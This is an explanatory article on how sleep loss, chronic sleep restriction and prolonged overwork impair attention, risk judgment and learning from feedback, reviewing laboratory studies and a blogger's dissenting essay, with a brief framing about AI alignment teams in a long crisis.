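# Sleep loss and prolonged overwork as threats to judgment in long crises

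## What fatigue is and how its effect on judgment is measured

Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform. It comes from sleep loss, long periods awake, work during the body's night, or long work without rest. Researchers have studied it most in occupations where one tired person can hurt many others, such as driving, flying, medicine and navigating ships. A crisis that lasts for weeks or months can expose the people who manage it to all of these causes, at a time when their decisions matter more than usual. If rapid AI progress forced a long run of decisions within a few months, the same could happen to an AI developer's alignment team, which works on making the developer's systems behave as intended and judges whether they do.

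Few researchers doubt that sleep loss slows reactions. Its effect on judgment is less certain, partly because judgment covers several abilities that need different tests, and partly because people are often tired for more than one reason.

### Four sources of fatigue

The most familiar source of fatigue is time spent awake. Performance holds up fairly well through an ordinary waking day of about 16 hours and then declines, even in someone who slept well the night before. Staying awake through at least one whole night is called total sleep deprivation.

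Sleep loss also accumulates when a person sleeps less than they need for many nights in a row, without missing a whole night. This is called chronic sleep restriction. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) defines the debt as the cumulative hours of sleep lost relative to that person's own daily need. Someone who needs eight hours but sleeps six and a half would build up a debt of 15 hours in ten nights, without ever being awake for 18 hours at a stretch. Attention keeps getting worse over two weeks of such nights.

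Time of day affects fatigue separately from hours awake. The body's roughly 24-hour cycle, the circadian rhythm, reaches its low point at about six in the morning in young adults, according to *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (Skeldon and Dijk, 2025). A nurse who sleeps all afternoon before a night shift has been awake only a few hours when it starts, but she still has to work through that low point.

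Finally, people tire of the task itself. During monotonous watching, they respond more slowly and their attention fails more often as the minutes pass. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* looked for it within a single ten-minute test.

Experiments rarely isolate one of these sources. If volunteers get up at seven and stay awake all night, they have been awake for 23 hours by six the next morning, and a bad score then could come from the long wakefulness, the body clock, or both.

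Burnout is lasting exhaustion and detachment from work that builds up under long strain and does not go away after a few nights of good sleep. Acute stress is the body's short-lived reaction to a threat or sudden demand, and it can occur in someone who is fully rested. Prolonged overwork means working well over normal weekly hours for weeks or months. It can occur with or without short sleep, and it may bring any of these conditions with it.

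### The two-process model

The two-process model is the standard account of how hours awake and time of day combine. One process is sleep pressure, which rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the circadian rhythm. Alexander Borbély proposed the model in 1982, and two years later Daan, Beersma and Borbély added thresholds for sleeping and waking. Skeldon and Dijk write that all current models for managing fatigue risk are based to some degree on its principles.

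Sleep pressure, H, runs on a scale from 0 to 1 and follows one equation in waking and another in sleep:

Awake: H(t) = 1 − (1 − H₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

Asleep: H(t) = H₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

Here t is the number of hours since the person last woke up or fell asleep, and H₀ is the pressure at that moment. Pressure builds during waking with a time constant of 18.2 hours and drains during sleep with a time constant of 4.2 hours, so it drains much faster than it builds. A person falls asleep when the pressure reaches an upper threshold, on average 0.67, and wakes when it has dropped to a lower threshold, on average 0.17. In one common version, the circadian rhythm raises both thresholds by up to 0.12 during the body's day and lowers them by up to the same amount at night.

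If someone wakes with a pressure of 0.17, the exponential term after 16 hours is e^(−16/18.2), or 0.415, so the pressure is 1 − 0.83 × 0.415 = 0.66, just below the average threshold for falling asleep. After 24 hours, the term is 0.267 and the pressure is 0.78.

The eight extra hours add only 0.12, a quarter of what the first 16 hours added. In this model, much of what people feel at the end of a night awake must therefore come from the body clock. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* uses a version of the model that defines sleepiness as sleep pressure minus 0.1333 times a circadian signal. If that signal swings between about −1 and 1, the clock alone changes sleepiness by roughly 0.27 between its best and worst hours, more than twice the effect of staying awake from the 16th hour to the 24th.

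People can stay awake above the upper threshold. Skeldon and Dijk describe this as "wake effort", in which some additional drive has to push the threshold up. The model's inventors thought that light, coffee and motivation could all shift it. This fits the common experience of people staying up long past their bedtime in an emergency, but it does not show how well they work while doing so.

The time constants are based on a study of only eight healthy people, according to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*, and nobody has yet found a bodily measure that corresponds to the thresholds. Skeldon and Dijk add that researchers usually track sleep pressure through slow brain waves during sleep, which may not run on the same timescale as the process that determines when people sleep. A related model uses time constants of about 45 hours, and Skeldon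 and Dijk think such longer constants may be better for predicting performance.

A more serious problem with the model appears over many nights. If a person sleeps four hours and stays awake for 20 every day, the pressure moves toward a new steady level, and the share of the gap that remains after each day is e^(−20/18.2) × e^(−4/4.2), or 0.13. Within three days almost none of the gap remains, and the pressure levels off. (Constants of 45 hours give a daily share of 0.59 and a plateau after about a week.) Van Dongen and colleagues also calculated that four hours in bed a night should raise average waking pressure to about 133 percent of its normal level within a few days and hold it there. The electrical activity of their volunteers' brains did not contradict this prediction, but the volunteers' attention kept declining after the predicted plateau. The three researchers suspect a further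 process that nobody has identified. For now, the model is a reasonable guide to a single long night but a poor one to a month of short nights, and its plateau is not evidence that people get used to too little sleep.

### The psychomotor vigilance task

The attention scores in that comparison came from the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), the most widely used performance test in sleep research. A person watches a screen for ten minutes. A millisecond counter appears at random intervals of two to ten seconds, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. In the version that *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance* describes, the stopped counter shows the reaction time for one second. Presses within 130 milliseconds do not count as valid, and the counter times out after ten seconds without a press. The task takes almost no learning, so volunteers can repeat it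 many times a day without practice hiding the effect of sleep loss.

Researchers count a response slower than 500 milliseconds as a lapse, or failure of attention. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* treats responses slower than three seconds, during which people's eyes are about 95 percent likely to be closed, as brief episodes of sleep. When people respond within half a second, their eyes are more than 95 percent likely to be open. Banks and Dinges (2007), in *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction*, report that lapses can stretch to well over ten seconds as sleep loss continues. They describe the underlying condition as an unstable waking state, in which the balance between the brain systems that start sleep and those that maintain waking shifts from moment to moment. On this view, a tired person can respond normally for a while and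 then miss something entirely, and an average reaction time would show little of that.

People also differ in how much sleep loss impairs them. Van Dongen and colleagues kept 15 healthy volunteers awake for 36 hours on two occasions, two to four weeks apart, each time after a week with 12 hours in bed per day. On the PVT and three other tests, stable differences between people accounted for 79 to 96 percent of the variation in scores, so those who did badly the first time mostly did badly again. Some of this consistency may reflect ordinary skill at the tests, since the scores seem to measure performance while sleepless rather than each person's decline from a rested baseline. Even so, a group average is an uncertain guide to how a particular crisis manager will cope.

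### The comparison with alcohol

A count of lapses means little to an employer or a regulator, so Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, compared the effect of fatigue with that of alcohol, which already has legal limits. They used a single test of hand-eye coordination to measure performance during a long stretch awake and after drinking, and concluded that moderate fatigue impaired people more than the legally prohibited level of alcohol did.

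Other researchers later widened the comparison to eight tests. Their 39 volunteers, 30 from a large road transport company and nine from the Australian army, each stayed awake for 28 hours and, separately, had four drinks an hour apart that raised their blood alcohol to about 0.1 percent. After 17 to 19 hours awake, or around midnight for someone who got up at six, they did as badly on most tests as they did at a blood alcohol of 0.05 percent, a drink-driving limit in many countries.

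This is the origin of the popular claim that 17 hours awake are as bad as 0.05 percent alcohol. The claim is looser than it sounds, because the averages in the larger experiment include only volunteers whose performance fell to the 0.05 percent alcohol level between roughly their 13th and 23rd hours awake. More than three quarters of the volunteers reached that level on several measures of speed, but only about 40 percent did on the accuracy measures of two tests. The averages leave out the rest. That selection may also explain the odd result that performance matched the effect of twice as much alcohol only about an hour later.

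How much alcohol matches a given loss of sleep also depends on the test. In the experiment in *Ethanol and sleep loss*, each participant received four doses of either alcohol or sleep loss on separate days. Sleep loss was 2.7 times as potent as alcohol in shortening the time people needed to fall asleep during the day, but equally potent in slowing reactions on the PVT. Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003), in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, also object to the earlier comparisons because people improve with practice at the tests, which distorts any measure of decline, and because the earlier researchers chose an unsuitable statistic to measure change.

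The comparison between tiredness and drunkenness is still a useful warning about driving home after a very long day. However, the volunteers missed only one night of sleep and had slept about seven hours beforehand, so the results cannot be used to estimate impairment in the fifth week of a crisis. Equal scores on a coordination test also do not mean that a tired person and a drunk one would make the same decisions, and none of the eight tests had the volunteers weigh a danger or abandon a plan.

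### The parts of judgment

To find out whether fatigue harms judgment, researchers have to break it into abilities they can test separately. Five matter most in a long crisis:

- Sustained attention is the ability to keep watching for a signal and to respond when it comes. The PVT measures this.
- Error detection is noticing that something, including one's own work, has gone wrong. Researchers can plant faults in a task and count how many a person misses, or record whether people correct their own slips.
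- Risk assessment is judging how likely and how bad the possible outcomes of a choice are. Gambles with stated odds are one way to test it.
- Revising a plan after bad news depends on a person's response to results. A test can change which choice pays off, without warning, and record how long the person sticks with the old one. Someone who responds too weakly to outcomes and so repeats a failing choice shows feedback blunting.
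- Knowing one's own state is the ability to tell how impaired one is. Researchers compare people's ratings of their sleepiness with their actual scores. In the study reported in *Functional Polymorphisms in Dopaminergic Genes Modulate Neurobehavioral and Neurophysiological Consequences*, for instance, participants filled in a sleepiness scale immediately before every PVT.

Attention supports the other four. A manager who misses an alarm can't assess the risk behind it, so lapses are relevant to judgment even though they are a crude measure. But the PVT involves one known signal and one correct response. It doesn't require anyone to choose between options, doubt a colleague's figures or give up on something that took a week to build. A person could do badly on it and still reason soundly about a question that interests him, or stop the counter promptly every time while clinging to a failed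 plan. Banks and Dinges list lapses of attention, slowed working memory and perseveration of thought (getting stuck on one line of thinking) as separate effects of short sleep.

In the eight-test experiment, sleep loss affected some tests far more than others. Between about the 13th and the 23rd hour awake, missed signals on the reaction-time test rose by 187 percent, while scores on a test of grammatical reasoning, and on another that combined memory with visual search, fell by only 5 to 10 percent. These small declines are weak evidence that a sleepless person can be trusted with a serious decision. The same two scores were only about 10 percent worse at a blood alcohol level of 0.1 percent, twice the driving limit in many countries, and few people would trust a drunk colleague with such a decision.

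## Fourteen nights of short sleep in the laboratory

People who manage a long crisis are more likely to sleep five or six hours a night for weeks than to miss several nights in a row, and they feel that they are coping. Before 2003, experiments gave conflicting results on whether such people really do cope, and several had found little or no harm from four to six hours a night. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) objected that volunteers in those experiments had not stayed in the laboratory, so nobody could be sure that they had slept only the permitted hours or gone without coffee.

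### Four, six or eight hours in bed

Van Dongen's team studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38, who lived in the laboratory without caffeine. The team randomly assigned 35 to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. The other 13, all men, went three nights without sleep, staying awake for 88 hours. Every two hours while awake, the volunteers took the PVT and two other timed tests. They matched symbols to digits in the digit-symbol substitution test, which measured working memory, and did additions and subtractions in the other.

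The paper's abstract reports that six hours or less a night produced deficits equal to "up to 2 nights" of total sleep deprivation. It is easy to take this as the result for six-hour nights, but it combines two groups. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary from a company that sells scheduling software, separates them:

| Time in bed | PVT lapses after 14 nights | Working memory | Arithmetic |
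|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | no reliable change | improved with practice | improved with practice |
| 6 hours | as after one night awake | as after one night awake | short of one night awake |
| 4 hours | as after two nights awake | as after two nights awake | as after one night awake |

The eight-hour group took the same tests just as often, in the same surroundings, and did not get worse, so confinement and repeated testing cannot explain the decline in the other two groups. The comparison with whole nights awake is less reliable, because the researchers did not assign people at random to the sleepless group and each group had only 9 to 13 members. The volunteers also had no work to do between tests.

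### Hours awake beyond the limit

The researchers were puzzled that the four-hour group never did worse than the sleepless group, even though it lost much more sleep over two weeks than the sleepless group lost in three days. If the effects of lost sleep simply added up, the four-hour group should have done worse.

Van Dongen and his colleagues therefore counted hours awake instead. They assumed that a person can stay awake for a certain time each day without impairing their performance, and every hour beyond it adds to a running total. The limit that best fitted the PVT results was 15.84 hours, which leaves 8.16 hours for sleep. With that limit, lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total in both the restricted groups and the sleepless group.

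If time in bed counts as sleep, the sum is simple:

Excess per day = 24 − hours in bed − 15.84

Six hours in bed gives 2.16 excess hours awake a day, or about 30 over 14 days. Four hours gives 4.16 a day, or about 58, and eight hours gives 0.16 a day, or about 2. The daily allowance does not renew without sleep, so every hour awake after the first 15.84 counts as excess. Someone who stays awake through one night and the next day, for 40 hours, has an excess of about 24 hours. After two nights and 64 hours awake, it is about 48. The six-hour group's 30 hours are therefore nearest to one night awake and the four-hour group's 58 are nearest to two, as in the table. The researchers fitted the limit to the same volunteers, so this agreement is not independent support. The calculation also slightly understates the excess on the short schedules, because nobody sleeps for every minute in bed.

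The sleep researcher Charles Czeisler objected that this way of counting treats four hours of sleep the same as eight, crediting either with nearly 16 good waking hours. Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) replied with data from nine more volunteers, who had two hours in bed a night for three nights. With the full credit, their excess wakefulness should have grown by 6.39 hours a day, but they did worse than that predicted. The results fit only when the two researchers cut the credit to 4.59 hours, in proportion to how little deep sleep these volunteers got, an adjustment made after seeing the data. The formula is a useful summary for nights of four to eight hours, but it understates the harm of shorter ones.

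The limit also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 3.58 hours according to Soon. If individual limits followed a bell curve, slightly more than a quarter of people would have one above 18 hours and would build up no excess on six-hour nights. This estimate is very rough because there were so few volunteers, but it is a reason not to apply the average to everyone.

### Why the two-process model missed it

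The two-process model wrongly predicts a plateau within days because its modeled sleep pressure falls too fast during sleep. Four hours of sleep removes 61 percent of this pressure and eight hours removes 85 percent, so half a night provides nearly three quarters of the recovery of a full one. *Accounting for Partial Sleep Deprivation and Cumulative Sleepiness in the Three-Process Model* (2008) identifies the same fault in related models of alertness, which work well for one abnormal night but poorly for long restriction because their recovery curve is too steep.

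The steep curve matches the pattern of deep sleep, the stage with slow brain waves. On short nights, people keep most of their deep sleep and lose mainly the other stages. The model may therefore describe deep sleep well but still fail to predict attention. Sleeping deeply during a crisis doesn't show that the body has made up for the missing hours.

### Feeling no worse

The volunteers also rated their sleepiness on the seven-point Stanford scale, which runs from wide awake to losing the struggle against sleep. Three days without sleep raised the ratings by more than two points, while fourteen nights of four or six hours' sleep raised them by about one. According to Guzzetti and Banks (2022), in *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, most of this smaller increase came in the first two or three days. The four-hour and six-hour groups felt about equally sleepy, although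 the four-hour group was performing much worse.

This is a serious problem for anyone who decides for himself when to stop. A manager on his tenth short night feels no worse than he did on the fifth, so he carries on, though his attention may have got worse every day in between. A rule that people should go home when they feel too tired would work far more reliably for someone who had been up all night than for someone in the second week of six-hour nights.

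The finding has limits, though. Feeling sleepy is different from judging one's own work, and a person might feel no sleepier but still know that he was making more mistakes. In an earlier experiment by David Dinges's group, people slept about five hours a night for a week. Their sleepiness ratings and performance followed much the same course, and the ratings tended to worsen a day before performance did. Feeling tired may therefore be a fair warning of worsening performance in the first week but a poor one after that.

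### Whether the decline levels off

In the same year, Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003) reported different results in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*. Their 66 volunteers, all with commercial driving licences and aged 24 to 62, spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for seven nights. The three-hour group got steadily worse. The five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed at first, then appeared to settle at a lower speed, which the researchers took as a sign that the brain adapts to short sleep. Lapses increased in the five-hour group but not in the seven-hour group.

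The detailed results support this plateau only weakly. The five-hour group was still slower on days five to seven than on days one and two, and its lapses rose clearly above their starting level only on the last two days. This could equally be a slow decline that a one-week experiment was too short to follow. The evidence that seven hours in bed is harmful is weak, because the seven-hour group, which slept about 6.3 hours a night, never differed reliably in speed from the nine-hour group during the restricted week.

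A larger experiment falls somewhere between the two. Banks, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term influence of sleep/wake history on the dynamic neurobehavioural response*, gave 62 adults two spells of five nights with four hours in bed, separated by a single night that ranged from no sleep to 12 hours in bed. Eight others had ten hours in bed every night. Lapses rose almost in a straight line during the first spell and more slowly during the second. This confirms that deficits build up over more than a week, though they may eventually stop growing. The experiment had only ten restricted nights, fewer than the 2003 experiment, so it cannot show what happens in the second month of a crisis.

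### One long night is not enough

In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010) tested whether adults could recover from several short nights by sleeping longer for one night, as many people do on Saturday after a bad week. Of the 159 participants, 142 spent four hours in bed on each of five nights, then had one recovery night of between zero and ten hours in bed. The other 17 had ten hours in bed every night. People recovered more when they slept more on the recovery night, but even those given ten hours in bed that night, who slept nearly nine, had not returned to normal on the PVT or in how sleepy and tired they felt.

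After their week of restricted sleep, Belenky's volunteers had eight hours in bed on each of three nights, but this did not fully restore their performance either. The three-hour group improved considerably after the first night, then stopped improving before it reached its starting level. The five-hour group showed no reliable recovery. *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods* followed people for seven days after a long stretch of short sleep. Their reaction times recovered, but their accuracy recovered only in part. *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* lists some experiments in which recovery sleep improved performance and others in which deficits remained, and suggests that differences between people may explain some of the disagreement.

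In the 2023 experiment, people who slept longer on the single free night did better the next day, although even 12 hours in bed did not bring them back to normal. Once four-hour nights resumed, that advantage mostly disappeared, and within a few days all the groups were close to the course they had been on before the free night. A night with no sleep also had little lasting effect, though only five people were in that group. Performance seemed to depend on the pattern of sleep over the past week or more, which one good or bad night hardly changed.

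A crisis team that takes one night off after five short nights can therefore expect to perform better the next day, but not to recover fully. Extra sleep beforehand may help more. Guzzetti and Banks describe an experiment in which some people spent ten hours a night in bed for a week before seven nights of three hours. Their performance declined less than that of people who had kept to their usual seven hours, and they recovered faster afterwards. In another experiment they review, performance depended on total time in bed over 24 hours, whether people took it all at once or split it between a night and a nap.

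### Some people cope much better

Sleep loss impairs colleagues on the same schedule to different degrees, and their recent sleep explains only part of the difference. The Pennsylvania laboratory that ran the 14-night experiment kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours three times, twice after a week with 12 hours in bed a night and once after a week with six. They slept about four hours less a night in the short week than in the long ones. Even so, the differences between people were large compared with the effect of the short week, and their scores when rested did not explain who would do badly.

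An earlier experiment by the same group measured each person's decline from their own rested level, so that ordinary skill at the test wouldn't affect the comparison. Ten people stayed awake for 40 hours on two occasions. Stable differences between them accounted for 58 percent of the variation in how much worse they got, so resistance to sleep loss does seem to be a lasting trait.

The differences among the 21 volunteers fell into three separate clusters: how tired they felt, how well they handled mental tasks, and how well they kept up their attention. The person who complains most may therefore be doing fine, while someone who says he thrives on five hours may be missing things. An employer who wanted to know who copes well would have to test people while they were short of sleep, because asking them would mostly reveal how tired they feel.

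### The dispute over "Theses on Sleep"

The best-known case against much of this research comes from Alexey Guzey, a blogger outside the field who had earlier published a long list of errors in Matthew Walker's bestseller *Why We Sleep*. In his 2022 essay *Theses on Sleep*, he argued that people can probably adapt to one or two hours less sleep a night without harm. He had cut his own sleep from about seven and a half hours to just under six, and estimated that this gave him 33 extra days of waking life a year. He compares short sleep to fasting and exercise, which most people consider healthy although they also feel bad at first. He also cites 84 hunter-gatherers who slept 6.5 hours a night on average, a family in which carriers of a mutation sleep about two hours less than their relatives, and solo sailors who race on roughly five hours of sleep a day.

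He also criticizes the quality of the evidence. Most sleep experiments are small and were not preregistered, he writes, which leaves researchers room to pick out the results that work. He found one preregistered experiment on sleep and cognition, by economists at Harvard and MIT, and it showed no benefit of sleep on any of its main outcomes. He accepts that short sleep makes people sleepier but denies that it makes them more stupid, and he treats much everyday sleepiness as boredom. In his view, the PVT is a poor test of the mind because waiting for a counter to appear is very dull.

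Boredom alone cannot explain the lapses, because the eight-hour group took the same dull test every two hours for two weeks without a reliable rise in lapses. Boredom can matter only if sleep loss makes people worse at withstanding it. That is quite plausible, since *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* reports that sleep loss makes performance decline faster within each PVT session. But a crisis also includes plenty of dull work, such as reading logs or checking a colleague's figures for the third time, and a lapse during that work can have serious consequences. In the 14-night experiment, short sleep also harmed performance on tests of working memory and arithmetic, neither of which consists of waiting.

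Guzey's argument is stronger if he means only that a bad PVT score does not prove bad reasoning. Tucker, Whitney and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of sleep deprivation on dissociated components of executive functioning*, separated the parts of several mental tasks and found that sleep deprivation left some of the higher-level parts intact. They question whether it harms every ability that relies on attention. Their result is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about strategic decisions from a count of lapses.

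Belenky and colleagues give him some support on adaptation, since they also use the word. But they mean that performance settles at a lower level, and their volunteers were still below their starting point after three full nights. The hunter-gatherer figures show how long people slept, but not how they would have done with more sleep. They are also closer to the laboratory results than they look, because 6.5 hours of measured sleep is slightly more than Belenky's seven-hour group got, and that group showed little harm. The mutation is good evidence that some people need less sleep, but it doesn't show whether the rest of us could learn to. His complaint about sample size is fair for each of the 2003 experiments on its own. It is weaker against the general finding, since the 2010 and 2023 experiments restricted the sleep of another 204 people and again found deficits.

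Guzey's remaining evidence is his own experience. He reports averaging just under six hours of sleep for 180 days while writing and working. He also reports trying four hours a day for about two weeks and finding no change in his mental abilities. These reports show that at least one person can sleep this little for months without an obvious collapse. They also fit the laboratory evidence, in which a sizeable minority might build up no deficit on six-hour nights. Guzey warns that his brain is "not very normal", and he naps several times a week.

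They cannot show that he was unimpaired. He had no comparison group, he knew which days were the short ones, and practice would hide a moderate decline on many tests. His friends noticed nothing, but friends don't count errors in conversation. His general sense of being fine is the weakest evidence, because in the laboratory self-rated sleepiness stopped rising while performance kept falling. He also admits he finds it harder to stay awake in boring calls, which is close to what the PVT measures.

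## Experiments on risk-taking and learning from errors after sleep loss

Guzey suspects that dull tests exaggerate the harm of sleep loss. Harrison and Horne (2000), in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, describe a similar belief as the prevailing view among sleep researchers at the time. On that view, tired people try harder when a problem is interesting, and the extra effort makes up for their tiredness. There was decent evidence for this. Paying people or telling them their scores could remove the harm even on dull tests, and Horne had noted in 1988 that reading comprehension and IQ scores suffered little until the second night awake. If this view is right, people who manage a crisis have less to fear from sleep loss, because few jobs are more absorbing.

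In 1964, a researcher named Wilkinson asked trained naval personnel to play two simulated battle games after 30 to 60 hours without sleep. In one game, they tracked and intercepted targets as well as ever, even though the game was long. In the other, they had to plan ahead and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each action, and they did much worse after 30 hours without sleep. Wilkinson thought they had lost interest in the second game, but Harrison and Horne point out that it also demanded far more planning.

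### A plan that stopped working

In *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (1999), Yvonne Harrison and James Horne tested the effects of sleep loss with a business game. Ten healthy, trained and highly motivated people each went through two 36-hour trials, one with a night's sleep and one without. In the game, which trains managers and business students, they promoted a product and tried to dominate its market. They played in one-hour sessions, each beginning with the results of their last decisions. As the game went on, the market filled up, and decisions that had worked early on stopped working.

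The players also took a half-hour test of critical reasoning about long, complex written material. This test would show whether a sleepless player who failed at the game had simply not taken in the information.

After 32 to 36 hours awake, the sleepless players did so badly that they went bankrupt or came close. They relied increasingly on decisions that had worked earlier and put extra effort into parts of the game that hardly affected the result. Performance in the game did not deteriorate in the trial with sleep. Scores on the reasoning test did not fall in either trial.

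The players were trying hard, so lack of interest is a poor explanation. The contrast with the reasoning test is also worrying in practice. A manager who has been up all night might read a long report and explain it correctly to a colleague, who would conclude that the manager was fit to work. The manager might still go on with a plan that the report had shown to be failing.

The experiment had only ten participants, though, and Harrison and Horne concede that suitable measures of success for such a task are hard to find. The experiment shows that something beyond comprehension failed, but a realistic game mixes too many abilities to show what it was.

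### Feedback blunting

Paul Whitney, John Hinson and colleagues at Washington State University used a much simpler task in *Feedback Blunting* (2015). Twenty-six adults aged 22 to 40 lived in a laboratory for six days. The researchers randomly chose 13 of them to stay awake for 62 hours, while the others slept normally.

In the task Ferguson describes in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. "Go" numbers called for a response and "no go" numbers did not, but nobody told the participants which were which. They had to learn this from the pretend money they won for correct responses and lost for errors. Once the participants had started to learn the two sets, the researchers swapped them without warning.

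Rested participants noticed the swap within 8 to 16 numbers, but sleep-deprived participants still had almost no success after 40. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that reflects emotional arousal, also changed less when they saw the results of their choices. They had the usual lapses of attention, but these could not explain their failure after the swap. Their scores on a test of searching working memory were not significantly worse.

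Whitney's team called the weakened response to outcomes "feedback blunting." They suggest that a sleepless person may register an error but not be much affected by it, either because the bad result carries less emotional weight or because the brain does not connect it to the choice that caused it. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* develops the second idea and compares sleepless people to patients with amnesia, who can also reason logically but struggle to learn from the results of their choices. A written record of each decision and its result might help someone who fails to connect the two, but it might do little for someone who sees the connection and doesn't care enough. Neither work tested such a record.

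The sleepless group also had trouble learning the original rule, so clinging to an old rule does not fully explain its later failure. Sixty-two hours awake is extreme, but the effect does not seem to require that long without sleep. The laboratory found the effect again after 30.5 hours, using a version of the task that demanded less working memory, and Honn, Hinson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive flexibility*, conclude that the problem is distinct from failing vigilance.

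### When someone announces the new rule

In a real crisis, people are often told that the plan has changed. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017) tested a similar situation in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*. Of the 49 adults in the study, 34 stayed awake for 31.5 hours and the other 15 slept. Participants saw pairs of letters, one letter at a time. They clicked the left mouse button when an X followed an A, and the right button after any other pair. After 160 trials, the researchers told them to click the left button when a Y followed a B instead.

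Most of the sleepless participants learned the new rule but could not fully suppress the old one. They clicked correctly on 85 percent of the new target pairs, compared with 95 percent in the rested group. But they also treated the old pair as a target on 11 percent of the trials in which it appeared, compared with 1 percent in the rested group.

The researchers also compared people with different variants of a gene for a dopamine receptor. Those with one variant adapted to the new rule almost as well without sleep as with it, although their attention suffered as much as anyone's. This supports the view that sleep loss impairs flexibility and attention separately, but the comparison split 34 people into three groups, so it needs repeating. The result is also slightly at odds with that of Tucker and colleagues, whose sleepless volunteers resisted interference from earlier material in a memory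 test as well as before. Perhaps sleep loss affects the ability to stop a practiced response more than the ability to set aside an old memory.

### Losses in a dice game

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, followed 37 male students through 36 hours awake. Seven times, starting with a baseline test, the students played a dice game of 18 throws. Before each throw they bet on one, two, three or four numbers, and they knew the odds and the stakes:

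| Numbers chosen | Chance of winning | Amount won or lost | Average result per throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1,000 yuan | −667 yuan |
| 2 | 2 in 6 | 500 yuan | −167 yuan |
| 3 | 3 in 6 | 200 yuan | 0 |
| 4 | 4 in 6 | 100 yuan | +33 yuan |

The best strategy is to bet on four numbers every time. After 20, 32 and 36 hours awake, the students made worse bets than at baseline. They stayed with safe bets after winning on one as often as before, but they switched to a safe bet less often after losing on a risky one.

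Sleep loss cannot explain the weaker response to losses, although it looks like feedback blunting. The response had already dropped after eight hours awake, at three in the afternoon of an ordinary day, and it got no worse between then and the 32nd hour. The students may have grown careless as they repeated the game, or the first test may have been unusual, but there was no rested group to settle the question. The worse bets from the 20th hour are better evidence of an effect of sleep loss, though they also lack a rested group for comparison.

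Xu's team also disagrees with Whitney's team about attention. Using measurements from baseline and the 36th hour, they calculated that slower reactions on a five-minute PVT partly accounted for the riskier bets. The result was barely statistically significant. Both measures got worse over the same 36 hours in the same people, so the calculation cannot show that one caused the other.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

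Skin responses reflect brain activity only indirectly, but researchers have also scanned people's brains after a sleepless night. Pharmacy Times' *One night of sleep deprivation may significantly impact decision making* reports that the brain then responded less to both wins and losses. This fits with feedback blunting. It is weaker evidence about error detection, because people can lose a gamble after a good choice or win after a bad one.

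In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours, then had three hours in bed the next night and eight the night after. Some tests required them to respond to one signal and hold back at another. After the three-hour night, they still responded too early, and to the wrong signal, more often than at baseline. Their speed recovered better than their accuracy. All the measures were back to normal after the eight-hour night.

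A crisis manager who sleeps for three hours after an all-nighter may therefore feel quick again while still making more mistakes than usual. The experiment did not address whether he would catch them.

### From avoiding losses to seeking gains

Some of the earliest evidence on risk comes from card games. Harrison and Horne had players make 120 picks from four packs in which every card carried a reward and some also carried penalties. The packs with large rewards lost money overall, while those with small rewards made a profit. Rested players learned to avoid the high-reward packs, but sleep-deprived players kept going back to them despite heavy losses, even after the researchers altered the packs at the 80th pick. *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation* (Killgore, Balkin and Wesensten, 2006) used a similar game with 34 people and also found that they made worse choices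 after sleep loss.

These games can't show whether a player returns to a losing pack because he likes taking risks or because he hasn't learned from his losses.

In *Sleep Deprivation Biases the Neural Mechanisms Underlying Economic Preferences* (2011), Venkatraman, Huettel and colleagues had volunteers choose between gambles with possible gains and losses, once when rested and once after a night without sleep. When rested, the volunteers tended to protect themselves against the worst losses, but after the sleepless night they shifted toward increasing their gains. Brain scans showed more activity in a region at the front of the brain that helps to assign value, and less in the anterior insula, whose response to losses also weakened. Vinod Venkatraman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Sleep deprivation leads to risky decisions, study finds* (2011) that a sleep-deprived person "doesn't care as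 much about the losses".

The shift was not correlated with the decline in PVT scores, according to the abstract reproduced in *Sleep deprivation biases economic risk-taking* (Bownds, 2011). The researchers took this to mean that sleep loss changes preferences independently of attention. But the study had only 29 volunteers (average age 22), too few to reliably detect anything but a fairly strong correlation.

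In another experiment, reported in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, people choosing between possible gains after one sleepless night paid less attention to the average payoff of each option and more to the chance of winning something. The experiment found no change in their attitudes to risk, ambiguity or loss. For example, a 90 percent chance of $10 is worth $9 on average, and a 50 percent chance of $30 is worth $15. Someone who looks mainly at the chance of winning will prefer the first option, which would look like caution but come from a cruder way of choosing.

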